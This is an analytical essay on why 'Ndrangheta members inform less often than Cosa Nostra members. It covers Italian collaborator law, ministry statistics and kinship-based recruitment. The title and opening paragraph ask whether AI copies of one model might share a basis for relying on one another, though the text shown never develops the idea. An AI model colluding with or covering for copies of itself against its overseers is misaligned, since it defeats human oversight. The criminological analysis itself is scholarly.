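# Kinship as the basis of trust in the 'Ndrangheta, and whether AI copies could have an equivalent

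## The two mafias and the Italian law on informants

The 'Ndrangheta is a mafia from Calabria, in southern Italy, and most of its clans consist of men from one blood family. Cosa Nostra, the Sicilian Mafia, does not require its members to be related. Scholars have long held that members of the 'Ndrangheta seldom give evidence against their own organisation, while members of Cosa Nostra often have. The usual explanation is that men are reluctant to send their brothers to prison. AI systems that are copies of one model, or descend from one, are more alike than brothers, which raises the question of whether their common origin gives them a reason to rely on one another.

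Criminals cannot use the courts to enforce their agreements with each other. A cocaine importer, for example, cannot sue a supplier who keeps the deposit and sends nothing. According to earlier research that Calderoni (2012) draws on in *The Structure of Drug Trafficking Mafias*, most drug-trafficking groups are small and change shape quickly because their members have no courts to turn to and live under constant threat of arrest. Once the police hold one partner, a prosecutor can offer him a shorter sentence for naming the rest, and he knows that each of the others may get the same offer. Partners can easily promise silence beforehand, but no court will enforce that promise.

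Criminals can reduce the danger by limiting how much most of their associates know. Calderoni reconstructed two 'Ndrangheta cocaine networks from judges' arrest orders, which quoted tapped telephone calls and described meetings. In one network, 31 of the 92 people had contact with just one other person, as did 55 of the 128 people in the other. Many of them were customers or chance acquaintances, so caution explains only part of the pattern. The few men at the centre of such a network still know enough to get each other convicted, so they need some other basis for trust.

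### The 'Ndrangheta and Cosa Nostra

According to the 'Ndrangheta's legend, three Spanish knights, Osso, Mastrosso and Carcagnosso, founded it in the fifteenth century. Bastrup-Birk (2026), in *Shadow orders*, traces the organisation to the mid-nineteenth century at the latest, when it went by other names, including the Onorata Società (Honoured Society). He connects its rise with a weak state and a poor, politically excluded region. Sergi and Lavorgna (2016), in *'Ndrangheta*, also point to how the clans learned to tap the public money that poured into Calabria from the 1970s for projects including a motorway and a port.

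The 'Ndrangheta's basic unit is the 'ndrina, or clan. Clans in the same area form a *locale*, which controls that territory. According to OCCRP's *What is the 'Ndrangheta?* (2021), a guide by a network of investigative journalists, the next level is three district bodies, for the west coast, the east coast and the city of Reggio Calabria. The top level is a supreme council, the Crimine.

The clans recognised common coordinating bodies only after the second of two feuds. Sergi and Lavorgna report more than 200 deaths in the first, around Reggio Calabria between 1974 and 1977, and more than 700 in the second, between 1985 and 1991. The trust that kinship created within a clan evidently did not extend to other clans.

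The extent of the Crimine's authority is disputed. Sergi and Lavorgna reject the view that the 'Ndrangheta is a single organisation under one command. They argue that coordination is strong around Reggio Calabria and much looser in the provinces further north, where clans imitate one another's behaviour without always sharing a hierarchy. If they are right, a Calabrian informant can probably reveal most about his own clan, and so about his own relatives. Secrecy inside the organisation further limits what he knows. Sergi and Lavorgna describe a high rank called the Santa, which only its holders can confer and which they hide from ordinary members. It gave a few bosses access to masonic lodges and, through them, to politicians and professionals.

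Calderoni gives an official figure of about 5,000 members, and OCCRP a range from 5,000 to 10,000 worldwide. OCCRP attributes the uncertainty partly to the shortage of informants and partly to the difficulty of telling a sworn member from a man who merely works with the clan. Any calculation of the share of members who inform is therefore uncertain too.

Cosa Nostra also calls its basic unit a "family", but while some members are brothers or cousins, many are unrelated. A Sicilian family is the group that controls a particular town or a quarter of Palermo, and it usually takes its name from the place. Neighbouring families form a district, and the heads of the districts sit on a Commission that dates from the 1950s, decades before the Calabrian clans agreed on anything similar. Investigators know this structure largely because a member, Tommaso Buscetta, began describing it to the judge Giovanni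 Falcone in 1984. His account was very important in the Maxi Trial of 1986–87, the mass prosecution of Sicilian mafiosi in Palermo. The comparable moment for the 'Ndrangheta was Operation Crimine, in which police arrested 305 people in July 2010.

### Omertà and the collaborator of justice

Omertà is the rule of silence towards the state. It forbids members to tell the police anything, even about men who have wronged them. It also applies to people outside the organisation, such as a builder who pays for protection and reports nobody. Article 416-bis of the Italian criminal code, which makes membership of a mafia a crime, defines the mafia method by the intimidation, subjugation and omertà that arise from the bond among members. Parliament added the 'Ndrangheta's name to that article only in 2010, as Sergi and Lavorgna point out. Both mafias have the rule, so omertà alone cannot explain why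 members of one would break it less often.

In this comparison, an informant is any member or associate who gives evidence against the organisation. A collaborator of justice is an informant whom Italian law formally recognises, a status that carries duties and benefits. Newspapers call him a pentito, a "repentant", which is not quite accurate because the state requires only useful evidence and a real danger to his life before protecting him, and considers remorse later, when he asks for early release from prison. The law has a separate category, the witness of justice, for a victim or bystander who testifies without having taken part in the crime.

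### What a collaborator gives and what he gets

Italy first used pentiti in the 1970s, against left-wing and right-wing terrorists. It had no programme to protect them when the first important Sicilians came forward, and Buscetta went to live in the United States under a new identity. According to an Italian Senate committee report on a later reform, the main sources of the rules were two decrees of 1991.

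The decree of 13 May 1991 reduces the sentence of someone who breaks with their accomplices in a mafia crime and works to limit its consequences, for example by helping prosecutors gather evidence. According to a record of debate in the lower house (Camera dei Deputati, 2001), a prison term of 12 to 20 years replaces a life sentence, and other sentences fall by between a third and a half.

The decree of 15 January 1991 deals with protection. It began as an emergency measure against kidnapping for ransom, which had supplied Calabrian clans with much of their early capital. Sergi and Lavorgna cite estimates of 250 to 400 billion lire in ransoms between the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, though an unknown share went to other criminals. *Decreto Legge 15 gennaio 1991 n. 8* (1991), an edition by Italy's highest court of appeal, the Corte Suprema di Cassazione, gives the decree's terms as they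 stood in 2008.

A commission decides each application for protection, normally on a prosecutor's proposal. It consists of a junior interior minister, who chairs it, two magistrates and five officials. The applicant must be in grave and present danger because of what he has told the authorities, and ordinary police protection must be inadequate. His statements must be reliable, and also new, complete or otherwise of great importance to an investigation. In judging the danger, the commission considers how the criminal group usually reacts and how much fear it can inspire locally.

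The collaborator then has 180 days, from the day he declares himself willing, to tell the prosecutor what he knows. He must cover the crimes he is questioned about, any other serious crimes he knows of, the people who committed them, and the money and property that he or other members control. He also signs a declaration that he is not withholding anything else that is particularly serious. If it proves false, he loses his protection. With narrow exceptions, courts cannot use what he tells prosecutors after the deadline as proof against other people. The article that imposes the duty excludes rumour but makes no exception for relatives. A Calabrian whose clan is his family therefore cannot leave out murders his father committed and still qualify.

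He also agrees to be questioned, to hand over the cash he made from crime, and to avoid contact with criminals. He must avoid other collaborators too, unless a judge allows contact for serious family reasons. If he got a lighter sentence by lying or withholding information, or if he commits a serious crime within ten years, prosecutors must ask a court to reopen the sentence.

In return he gets protection suited to the danger. This may be only police surveillance or a move to another town. In the most serious cases the state draws up a special programme, which can include a secret home, cover documents, legal and medical costs, and a monthly allowance of up to five times the basic state benefit for the elderly poor. Ministers can authorise a permanent change of name. Collaboration does not by itself end detention before trial, but it can bring earlier release after conviction. The decree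 of May 1991 reduces an 18-year sentence to between 9 and 12 years, and the collaborator can ask for parole or house arrest after serving a quarter of that, or 27 to 36 months. A collaborator with a life sentence must first serve ten years. In either case the court must be satisfied that he is remorseful and has no remaining link with the organisation.

The law's limits on who can be protected matter especially for a mafia made of families. Protection extends to people who live permanently with the collaborator. Others qualify only if their connection with him puts them in grave, present and concrete danger, and kinship or marriage alone is not enough. The state will not move a married brother who lives in the next street, for example, until someone shows that he is in such danger.

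The deadline and the minimum time in prison come from a reform that took years to pass. *Modifica della disciplina della protezione e del trattamento sanzionatorio* (Senato della Repubblica, 2001) records that the Senate approved the bill on 30 March 2000 and the Chamber amended it on 23 January 2001. It became Law 45 on 13 February. Critics had accused pentiti of inventing stories in exchange for favours, and a deadline leaves less room for them to add false memories when a benefit comes up for review. It also makes the decision harder for an honest collaborator, who has to start talking before he knows whether the commission will find his information valuable enough, though temporary protection covers him in the meantime. The change matters when comparing informants across the decades, because a Sicilian who talked in 1993 did so on easier terms than a Calabrian who talked in 2003. *Liberi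 di scegliere è legge* (Il Sole 24 Ore, 2026) describes a law parliament passed in 2026 to extend help to minors and relatives who want to leave mafia families.

### Credible commitment and the claim about kinship

Economists call a promise a credible commitment when some arrangement would make the person who breaks it suffer enough that others can rely on it. One such arrangement is a hostage, which in this sense means anything a man values that others can harm if he breaks his word. A shop that rents out bicycles may ask a customer to leave his identity card at the counter. The card is worth nothing to the shop, but replacing it would take the customer time and effort, so the shop lets a stranger ride away. The arrangement fails if the customer does not care about the card or can get it back without returning the bicycle. A mafia member who is considering talking faces a similar calculation.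 Let G be what he gains by talking, H what he would lose if the others took revenge, and p the probability that they would do so. If he weighs only these things, he stays silent as long as p × H is greater than G.

The Italian rules affect all three quantities. A reduced sentence raises G. A secret home and a new name lower p, and protecting the people who live with the informant removes them from H, or at least makes them harder to reach. The rules can do much less about relatives who stay behind because they refuse to move or belong to the clan themselves. A man born into a clan may therefore have relatives who serve as hostages, though he never chose to offer them.

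Calderoni writes that ties of family, culture and hierarchy strengthen trust among members of the 'Ndrangheta and make the organisation exceptionally solid. As evidence, he notes that it has produced very few pentiti, or informants, compared with Cosa Nostra and the Camorra, the mafia of Naples. For both points he cites the criminologist Letizia Paoli, who was already writing about the 'Ndrangheta as an underestimated organisation in 1994.

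The argument has two weak points. Blood is only one of the things Calderoni lists. The 'Ndrangheta also has its own rituals, ranks and mythology, and a low number of informants cannot show whether kinship or one of these keeps members quiet. The number may also have little to do with trust. Bastrup-Birk describes an Italian government absorbed in its war with Cosa Nostra in the early 1990s while the Calabrians expanded their cocaine trade, and members who are not facing long sentences have little reason to bargain. A fair comparison would include how many members of each organisation were under arrest or on trial, as well as how many talked.

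## How many members inform in Calabria and in Sicily

Italy had 707 collaborators of justice under protection on 31 December 2024, according to the interior ministry's report to parliament, *Relazione sulle speciali misure di protezione* (2025). Of these, 126 were from the 'Ndrangheta, 143 from Cosa Nostra, 217 from the Camorra, 156 from mafia groups in Apulia in the south-east, and 65 from other organisations.

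The 'Ndrangheta therefore has fewer informants than any of the other three mafias, consistent with the traditional claim. But it has only 17 fewer than Cosa Nostra, a much weaker contrast than the one Calderoni drew in 2012.

### What the figure measures

The ministry sorts people by the organisation they belonged to or gave evidence about. A trafficker who bought cocaine from a Calabrian clan and later testified against it would count towards the 126, even if he never joined. Three of the 126 were foreign citizens, who are unlikely to have grown up in a clan. The tables do not separate sworn members from associates, so they cannot show how many men informed on blood relatives.

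The figure also covers only the people under protection on one day, so it leaves out those who informed on the mafia and have since left the programme. According to the Ministero dell'Interno, the commission that runs the programme provisionally admitted 71 collaborators in 2024 and ended protection for 207. It expelled 48 of those 207 for breaking the rules, and the others left mainly because they no longer met the conditions for protection.

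The count therefore depends on how long people stay under protection as well as on how many come forward. Suppose two mafias each produce ten new informants a year. If informants from the first stay for seven years and those from the second for five, the ministry will eventually count 70 from one and 50 from the other. The Ministero dell'Interno's *Relazione sulle speciali misure di protezione* (2022) gives an average of about seven years for people proposed by the anti-mafia prosecutors in Catanzaro, in Calabria, and five for those proposed by Palermo and Catania, in Sicily. If those averages reflect how long people usually stay, the recent count makes Calabrians look more willing to talk than they are.

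The count also misses most of the people who gave Cosa Nostra its reputation for producing informants. At the end of 2021 the Palermo prosecutors had 67 collaborators under protection, and only three of those cases dated from before 2000. In December 2024 only 65 of Italy's 707 collaborators were over 60, and a man who began informing at 35 in 1992 would have been 67 by then. So we can learn very little about the 1980s and 1990s by comparing the 2024 figures.

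The table counts every collaborator equally, however much he knew. Buscetta explained to the state how Cosa Nostra worked, while another collaborator may be able to identify only his own supplier. The Ministero dell'Interno's *Relazione sulle speciali misure di protezione per i collaboratori di giustizia* (2019) gives more recent examples of what collaborators and witnesses have revealed about the 'Ndrangheta. They described an offer to trade drugs for bitcoin with Colombians, who refused because they did not know how to use it, and a start-up in northern Italy that raised 126 million euros in bitcoin in three hours. A few well-placed informants can evidently still tell investigators a good deal.

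### Informants per member

If the 'Ndrangheta has 5,000 to 10,000 members, the range OCCRP gives, the 126 protected collaborators amount to between 1.3 and 2.5 per hundred members. This is only a rough guide to how many members ever talk. The 126 include people who were never members, which inflates the rate, and leave out everyone whose protection has ended, which lowers it.

Comparing this rate with Cosa Nostra's also requires an estimate of Cosa Nostra's size, which would be about as uncertain. It is easier to ask how large Cosa Nostra would have to be for the two rates to match. Since 143 is about 1.13 times 126, Cosa Nostra would need about 1.13 times as many members as the 'Ndrangheta, or roughly 5,700 if the 'Ndrangheta has 5,000 and 11,300 if it has 10,000.

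If Cosa Nostra is no larger than the 'Ndrangheta, its members are more likely to be under protection than Calabrians are. With 5,000 members each, for example, 2.9 per hundred would be under protection in Cosa Nostra and 2.5 in the 'Ndrangheta. If the 'Ndrangheta had 10,000 members and Cosa Nostra 5,000, the rates would be 1.3 and 2.9. Depending on membership, Cosa Nostra's rate could therefore be more than twice the 'Ndrangheta's or only slightly higher.

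### Whether the gap has narrowed

The Ministero dell'Interno's *Relazione sulle speciali misure di protezione* (2024) gives the same breakdown for 2022 and 2023, so together the figures cover two and a half years.

| Date | 'Ndrangheta | Cosa Nostra | Camorra | Apulian groups | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | 156 | 203 | 308 | 184 | 81 | 932 |
| 31 December 2022 | 148 | 188 | 297 | 183 | 75 | 891 |
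| 30 June 2023 | 138 | 167 | 275 | 180 | 77 | 837 |
| 31 December 2023 | 137 | 161 | 255 | 172 | 68 | 793 |
| 30 June 2024 | 128 | 159 | 237 | 167 | 62 | 753 |
| 31 December 2024 | 126 | 143 | 217 | 156 | 65 | 707 |

The ministry printed 61 for "others" in June 2022, but with that figure the row adds up to 20 less than its total. The table above uses 81, which matches the ministry's breakdown by sex.

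In June 2022 there were 77 'Ndrangheta collaborators for every 100 from Cosa Nostra, and by the end of 2024 there were 88. The gap fell from 47 people to 17. If the organisations were the same size and their members equally likely to be under protection, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 17 about one time in three, and a gap of at least 47 only once or twice in a hundred.

The gap closed because the number of Cosa Nostra collaborators fell by 60, while the number of Calabrian collaborators fell by 30. The total has been shrinking since a peak in 2016, and was still 1,189 at the end of 2018. Much of the recent fall comes from the commission, which ended protection for 88 collaborators in 2022, 152 in 2023 and 207 in 2024, and provisionally admitted 53, 50 and 71 in the same years. Cosa Nostra's figure may have dropped faster because more of its collaborators had reached the end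 of their programmes.

New cases are a better guide to how many people are coming forward. The ministry's report for 2021 lists them by prosecutors' office. The offices below are district anti-mafia directorates, which handle mafia cases in their areas.

| Office | Under protection, end of 2021 | Proposed 2019 | Proposed 2020 | Proposed 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catanzaro | 88 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
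| Reggio Calabria | 55 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| **Calabria** | **143** | **15** | **9** | **10** |
| Palermo | 67 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Catania | 94 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Caltanissetta | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Messina | 18 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Sicily** | **207** | **24** | **15** | **13** |

Over the three years, the Calabrian offices proposed 34 people and the Sicilian offices 52, or 65 Calabrians for every 100 Sicilians. The gap is wider than in the December 2024 count, as expected if Calabrians stay under protection longer. In 2021 alone the figures were 10 and 13, but the numbers are so low that trouble in a single clan could explain the change.

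Prosecutors' offices do not correspond exactly to criminal organisations. A member of the 'Ndrangheta who talks to prosecutors in Milan or Turin does not appear in the Calabrian rows, and a Sicilian office may propose someone from a gang outside Cosa Nostra. The commission's decisions probably distort the comparison less, since in 2021 it received 84 proposals for provisional protection from prosecutors across Italy and admitted 83 people. Most of the selection evidently happens earlier, when prosecutors decide whose evidence is worth proposing.

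Sergi and Lavorgna found the 'Ndrangheta's clans most closely coordinated in Reggio Calabria, where prosecutors had 55 collaborators, compared with 88 in Catanzaro. A more cohesive organisation could produce fewer informants, but it could equally be that Catanzaro's prosecutors deal with more members. The ministry does not publish the figures needed to tell which explanation is right.

The gap in the official count has narrowed mostly because people from Cosa Nostra have been leaving protection faster. The evidence that Calabrians have become more willing to inform is much weaker and comes mainly from Reggio Calabria.

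### Other explanations for the gap

Even where the gap is real, kinship may not be the cause, because the Italian state went after Cosa Nostra before it turned to Calabria. In 2010 parliament named the 'Ndrangheta in article 416-bis, but this probably mattered less than the Operation Crimine arrests that year, because prosecutors could already use the article against Calabrian clans.

If neglect kept the number of informers low, it should have risen a few years after the state turned its attention to Calabria, and in Reggio Calabria it did. The Ministero dell'Interno reports two or three proposals a year from 2001 until 2014, and then a marked increase. Of the 55 people under protection at the end of 2021, 63 per cent had entered in the previous six years.

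That percentage is weak evidence of an increase. People who entered earlier have had more time to leave, so recent cases will always make up a large share of those who remain. Rome's prosecutors had an even higher share, 76 per cent, and the national total was also rising until 2016. The number of proposals is better evidence. Reggio Calabria made four or five a year between 2019 and 2021, compared with two or three before 2014. State attention probably brought more people forward, but only a few each year.

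Mass trials are a related explanation, since members facing long sentences have more reason to bargain. Testing this would require comparing the number of informants per hundred defendants. If Sicilian prosecutors tried 2,000 members and 100 informed, while Calabrian prosecutors tried 500 and 25 informed, Sicily would have four times as many informants but the same rate, 5 per cent. The ministry's counts are not enough to rule out this explanation without the number of defendants from each organisation.

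Trials lead members to inform, but informants' evidence also leads to trials, as Buscetta's did to the Maxi Trial. Calabria may have had fewer mass trials partly because it had fewer informants like him. The lack of trials would then be a result of members' silence as well as a cause of it.

Explanations that rely on the benefits in the law also cannot account for Buscetta, who started talking seven years before the decrees of 1991.

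A common answer is that war inside Cosa Nostra had made silence dangerous for the losing side. The earlier formula, in which a man stays silent as long as p × H is greater than G, applies only if he and his family are safe when he says nothing. In a war, his enemies may harm them anyway. If the probability of that is q, talking adds only p − q to the risk, and he stays silent only if (p − q) × H is greater than G.

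If a man has a 60 per cent chance of suffering revenge if he talks and is safe if he stays silent, the state must offer him something worth more than 0.6 × H, where H is the harm he would suffer. If he has a 50 per cent chance of suffering the same harm even if he stays silent, an offer worth a little more than 0.1 × H is enough. If police protection can bring the risk from talking (p) below the risk from staying silent (q), talking is safer even without a shorter sentence.

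But Calabria had its two feuds as well, so internal violence alone does not distinguish the two organisations. The difference may be that in a feud between family clans, the people trying to kill a man belong to another clan, while his relatives are on his side. He could have his enemies arrested by talking, but the law would also require him to disclose his relatives' crimes. A Sicilian mafioso who is not related to the associates who have turned on him has less to lose. If this is right, a war gives a man a reason to talk, and kinship determines how many people he would have to betray. Testing the idea would need a count of the men who talked after each war, and the ministry's figures for the 2020s are too recent for that.

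The figures allow one test of the view that Calabrians as a whole are too frightened, or too neglected by the state, to testify. In ten half-yearly counts between June 2019 and June 2024, Italy was protecting between 21 and 23 witnesses of justice, as distinct from collaborators, in cases involving the 'Ndrangheta, and between seven and nine in cases involving Cosa Nostra. In June 2022, there were 23 witnesses and 156 collaborators for the 'Ndrangheta, against eight witnesses and 203 collaborators for Cosa Nostra.

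The 'Ndrangheta had almost three times as many witnesses as Cosa Nostra but fewer collaborators. General fear or a weak state should reduce both numbers, so the difference suggests that reluctance to inform is strongest among people inside the organisation.

The evidence is thin, because a few families can shift numbers this small. The count for the 'Ndrangheta dropped suddenly to 13 in December 2024, while the Camorra's rose from 13 to 19. The distinction between the two categories can also mislead in a mafia made of families. A clan member's wife or sister who has committed no crime may know as much as he does, and if she testifies the state will normally class her as a witness. Some of the witnesses in the 'Ndrangheta's high figure may therefore be relatives who talked.

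## How each mafia chooses and raises its members

A Calabrian clan treats a member's son as one of its own from infancy, so the older men have known him all his life by the time he takes an oath. Cosa Nostra also takes in members' sons, but it limits how many relatives can belong to the same Mafia family.

Calogero Marcenò gave an unusually detailed account of a member's path in the 'Ndrangheta. He was a Sicilian who joined in Lombardy, in northern Italy, and rose to lead the *locale* in Varese before he became an informant. A Milan judge quoted his statements at length in a 1994 arrest order against 395 suspects, and *La notte dei fiori di San Vito* (Cabras, 2019) reprints part of the order.

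### From birth to baptism

Marcenò told prosecutors that members often mark out a son as a future member on the day of his christening. After the church service, a member holds the baby in his arms, like a godfather, and says a few words of good wishes. All the members present kiss the child, who is then "half in, half out" of the organisation. When he joins, he will have more seniority than an outsider who joins at the same time.

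Catino, Aziani and Rocchi (2026) also report, in *Marrying for power*, that members regard their sons as young men of honour from birth, though the formal ritual comes later. In *An Underestimated Criminal Phenomenon*, Paoli explains that members picture the organisation as a tree, with the boss as the trunk and the young sons as the flowers.

Clans want many sons. Paoli quotes an informant who said members were obsessed with having them, because sons replace the men a clan loses and carry out its revenge. She also cites an interior ministry report on 20 of the most powerful clans in southern Calabria. Each had at least three brothers at its core, and four had seven.

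The evidence about the years between christening and initiation is patchier. Catino and colleagues write that women have traditionally taught the children loyalty, silence and honour. Ingrascì (2022), in *Microfisica del potere mafioso*, discusses cases from the juvenile court in Reggio Calabria, which can take children away from their parents. The judges found that some families raise their children in a culture of honour, vendetta and omertà, but they assessed each family separately and did not blame the whole area. These families had already come to the court's attention, so the cases cannot show how many clan households bring up children this way.

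A boy also learns from what happens to the men around him. The Washington Examiner's *Italy fights mafia with new strategy* describes a Calabrian family whose father, a reputed boss, died in a shooting during a turf war. One son was serving 30 years for murder, another was in jail for mafia crimes, and a third was in a prison psychiatric ward. At 16, the youngest son seemed likely to follow them.

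Meanwhile, his relatives are learning about him. An uncle who has watched him grow up knows whether he boasts, whether he loses his temper, and whether he kept quiet when the police searched the house. A stranger might hide a weakness from them for a few months, but a boy could hardly hide one for his whole childhood.

From the age of 14, the boy can go through the ceremony that members call baptism. In Marcenò's account, five members stand in a circle with their arms folded, and one of them answers for the newcomer. A boy who is already half in steps into the circle with both feet, while an outsider must start with one foot inside and one outside. Paoli adds that the candidate swears loyalty to the 'ndrina, cuts himself to draw a few drops of blood, and comes under the care of five godfathers. The blood represents a kind of artificial kinship. For a member's son, the ceremony adds obligations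 to men outside his immediate family, who have now seen him commit himself.

A member's son can still be refused. In April 2018 police recorded a father complaining to the alleged head of a group in Sant'Eufemia d'Aspromonte, in Calabria, that it had baptised his cousin's two sons but not his own. He wanted to know what they had that his boy lacked. He had heard that someone forgot to call the boy, and also that the boy needed to finish his studies, but he believed neither explanation. He suspected his own brothers, who had vetoed his son before. One brother had told the boy and another nephew that nobody would baptise them while he was in the clan. The father said he was ready to organise an attack on whoever had kept his son out.

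The conversation appears in *Sezioni unite penali sentenza n. 36958 2021* (Corte di Cassazione, 2021), a ruling on an appeal by the cousin's two sons against their detention. Their lawyers objected that the evidence consisted entirely of other people's conversations, so the recording is better evidence of how members argue about admission than of whether these two young men had joined. The uncles may have known something about their nephew that made him a bad recruit, in which case the family's knowledge helped keep out the wrong person. Or the brothers may have disliked each other, and a family quarrel kept out a suitable candidate.

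Factional politics also affected baptisms. The dispute began when a rival faction baptised several young men without telling the leaders. The leaders compromised by recognising those baptisms but suspending new ones. The alleged head of the other faction responded by holding his own baptisms to restore the balance.

### How outsiders join

Marcenò had no relatives to vouch for him. When he came out of prison, two members of the *locale* in Como approached him, one of them a man from his home town whom he had known for years. He hesitated, then agreed. The members made inquiries about him, and the other recruiter, a Calabrian, presented him at a ceremony and acted as his guarantor. Those present then voted on him in three rounds.

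After the vote, the candidate faced a test of courage. One member held a knife upright under his open hand while another pretended to strike the hand from above. They had put out a basin, as if to catch the blood, and watched whether he pulled away. The leader then gave him a gun or a knife and told him to commit a crime, perhaps against a friend. The leader rejected anyone who wavered. The candidate did not know that the members intended to stop him before he did any harm. Marcenò remembered that many candidates sweated and trembled.

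These checks are a quick substitute for what a boy's relatives learn about him over many years, and they are less reliable. A man who obeys a frightening order one evening may still talk when he is facing 20 years in prison. The clan therefore starts a recruit in a lower section that handles thefts and small extortions, and makes him wait at least six months for the next rank, so that members can watch him while he knows little. They also warn him that if he or anyone in his family betrays them, they will punish the whole family except his mother, which makes hostages of relatives who never joined.

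Outsiders can become leaders. Marcenò, a Sicilian, was running a *locale* when police arrested him, and members had made his newborn son "half in, half out" like any Calabrian's. A family can evidently become insiders in one generation. Cabras points out, however, that Marcenò's group had become unusually independent of Calabria, so it may have been readier than others to promote a Sicilian.

Marcenò eventually informed, and the prosecution relied mainly on him and one other collaborator. He was an outsider, which fits the idea that relatives are more reliable, but one man is very little evidence. His description of the rituals has some support. The officials who interviewed him noted a cross-shaped scar on his thumb, where he said members had cut him when he was promoted. The Independent's *How mobsters get 'made'* reports on police surveillance film of Calabrian bosses conferring a senior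 rank in a similar ceremony.

### The Sicilian limit on relatives

Members of a Sicilian family look for promising local men, then watch them and test their obedience. A candidate must be Sicilian and must not have a close relative in the police or the judiciary. Some have joined as young as 16. Dickie (2004), in *Cosa Nostra*, writes that the rules forbid a member to tell his blood relatives anything about the organisation, including that he belongs to it. A mafioso's son may well guess, but his father is not supposed to prepare him openly for membership the way a Calabrian father can.

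Catino and colleagues explain that Cosa Nostra also limits the number of relatives in one family, to prevent a group of kin from becoming a rival centre of power that puts its own interests first. Suppose a family of 50 men elects its boss by majority vote, so a candidate needs 26 votes. Ten brothers and cousins who always vote together need only 16 of the other 40 men, or 40 per cent. If the family admits only two of those relatives, they need 24 of the other 48, or half. A bloc can also secretly keep money from the boss or protect a cousin who has broken the rules.

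*Mafia rules* (Catino, 2015), a study of the Sicilian and American organisations, finds that their rules serve to coordinate members, contain conflict and keep secrets. Limiting relatives helps to contain conflict but probably makes secrets harder to keep, because more members have no close relative beside them and the other members have known them for less time.

In Calabria the clan is already a bloc of relatives, so it cannot be captured by one. But a family quarrel can become a quarrel inside the organisation, as nearly happened in Sant'Eufemia. A boss's incompetent son may also be hard to keep out. And if every clan is a family with its own interests, the clans have less reason to obey a common authority, which may help explain why they fought two long feuds before accepting such an authority.

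The two organisations are less different in practice than their rules suggest. Some Sicilian bosses come from mafia dynasties, including Matteo Messina Denaro, a boss's son whom police caught in 2023 after 30 years in hiding. Kinship also matters far beyond Italy. *Recruitment into organised criminal groups* (2020), a review of 47 studies, found that family, friendship and work connections all help to draw people into these groups, along with a criminal background and useful skills. The 'Ndrangheta is unusual because it recruits primarily among relatives and sets no comparable limit on them.

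The Sicilian rules also change. Paoli quotes Francesco Marino Mannoia, a Palermo informant, who said in 1989 that his family had once had about 120 members, too many for him to know them all. After years of arrests it had fewer than 50 and was choosing its men more carefully. In 1994 she saw no sign that the Calabrian clans had become more selective, and some of the strongest had more than 200 men. The Calabrians were apparently less worried about size because so many members of a clan were related.

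### Trust and talent

In *Mafia Organizations*, the sociologist Catino asks how mafias manage the trade-off between admitting relatives and attracting the most skilled recruits. Catino and colleagues explain that a clan already knows a great deal about its own relatives and has brought them up in its values. But if it recruits only relatives, it may not find anyone who can run a shipping company or hide money abroad.

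The difference can be large. Suppose one young man in 200 has the ability to run such a company. A clan with 20 sons and nephews has about a one in ten chance of having even one. An organisation that can choose from 2,000 young men in the area should find about ten.

Reuter and Paoli (2020), in *How Similar Are Modern Criminal Syndicates to Traditional Mafias?*, argue that traditional mafias demand a lifelong commitment to obey any order, and that this works only with recruits who already share their values. This limits Cosa Nostra's pool of recruits too, even where blood does not matter. Reuter and Paoli add that a talent for making money counts for less in a mafia career than in an ordinary criminal business.

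Catino and colleagues are puzzled that the 'Ndrangheta has nevertheless become one of the richest and most widespread mafias. Large families must help a little by giving the clan more people to choose from. Clans may also educate their own. The claim that the boy in Sant'Eufemia had to finish his studies may have been only an excuse, but whoever made it thought a father in the clan might accept it.

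Another explanation is that a clan can use skilled people without admitting them. Paoli writes that a clan's entourage is often up to ten times as large as its membership. She describes a 1993 case in which magistrates in Locri, on the east coast, investigated a man who officially owned nothing. They believed he was moving billions of roubles and millions of dollars for the clans through finance companies registered to front men in four Italian cities. These allegations come from an arrest order, not a conviction.

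Sometimes a clan does not need to hire anyone. Paoli quotes a bank's internal note from the 1970s about a loan to a Reggio Calabria boss. A clerk explained that the bank had skipped the usual questions about his property because he was well known in the city and commanded respect. The manager agreed, and the bank made the loan. The note is good evidence that staff at one bank obliged a boss, though they may have acted out of fear.

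The masonic lodges open to holders of the Santa may have been a more regular source of professionals. Bastrup-Birk, relying on a parliamentary inquiry, dates the decision to build links with them to the mid-1970s and lists lawyers, notaries, entrepreneurs and magistrates among their members. Cosa Nostra News' *Mafia Excellence* (2023), a blog article, reports a former grand master's testimony that, while in office between 1990 and 1993, he learned that the 'Ndrangheta controlled 28 of the 32 Calabrian lodges in his organisation. This evidence is much weaker, because he was passing on what he had heard and "controlled" could mean anything from having a few members in a lodge to commanding it. Neither source shows how many professionals worked for the clans or how much money they made for them.

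The cases show that some clans had outside help, but showing that this help makes up for a smaller pool of talent would require comparing clans that use many professionals with similar clans that use few. Clans may also need exceptional talent less than the dilemma implies. Much of the cocaine trade depends on paying suppliers, keeping appointments and not talking, all of which a trusted cousin of average ability can do. Paternoster's *Ties to Trust* (2024), which draws on three large police investigations, offers some support for this. Members of the same *locale* cooperated more when they were related, while cooperation between different *locali* depended mainly on formal rank.

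Using outside professionals brings back the risk of betrayal that recruiting relatives was meant to reduce. An accountant who launders money for a clan may have sworn no oath and have no relatives in it, so if prosecutors charge him, he has much the same reasons to talk as any other criminal's partner. The clan can limit the risk by telling him as little as possible, but he still knows where he has hidden its money.

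## Why a member with relatives inside stays silent

Suppose police arrest a clan's accountant and the boss's nephew on the same charges, and a prosecutor offers both men the same shorter sentence for giving evidence. The accountant would have to testify against clients, while the nephew would have to testify against his uncle, and probably his father and brothers too, because the law does not let a collaborator leave out his relatives.

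Kinship could keep a member silent in four ways. His relatives know him well, they share his gains and losses, the clan can harm them if he talks, and they are most of the life he would have to leave behind. The state can do something about some of these but almost nothing about others.

### What kinship adds

The clan's knowledge of its own sons remains useful after they join. Paternoster discusses Klaus von Lampe and Per Ole Johansen's 2004 distinction between individualised trust, which comes from long experience of a particular person, and generalised trust, which comes from assuming that everyone in a group follows the same norms. A brother can earn both. But his relatives' knowledge of him doesn't by itself give him a reason to keep quiet once he is in a cell. It may help them notice that he is wavering, for example because he has stopped asking after his uncles, but an unrelated gangster's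 childhood friends could notice the same thing.

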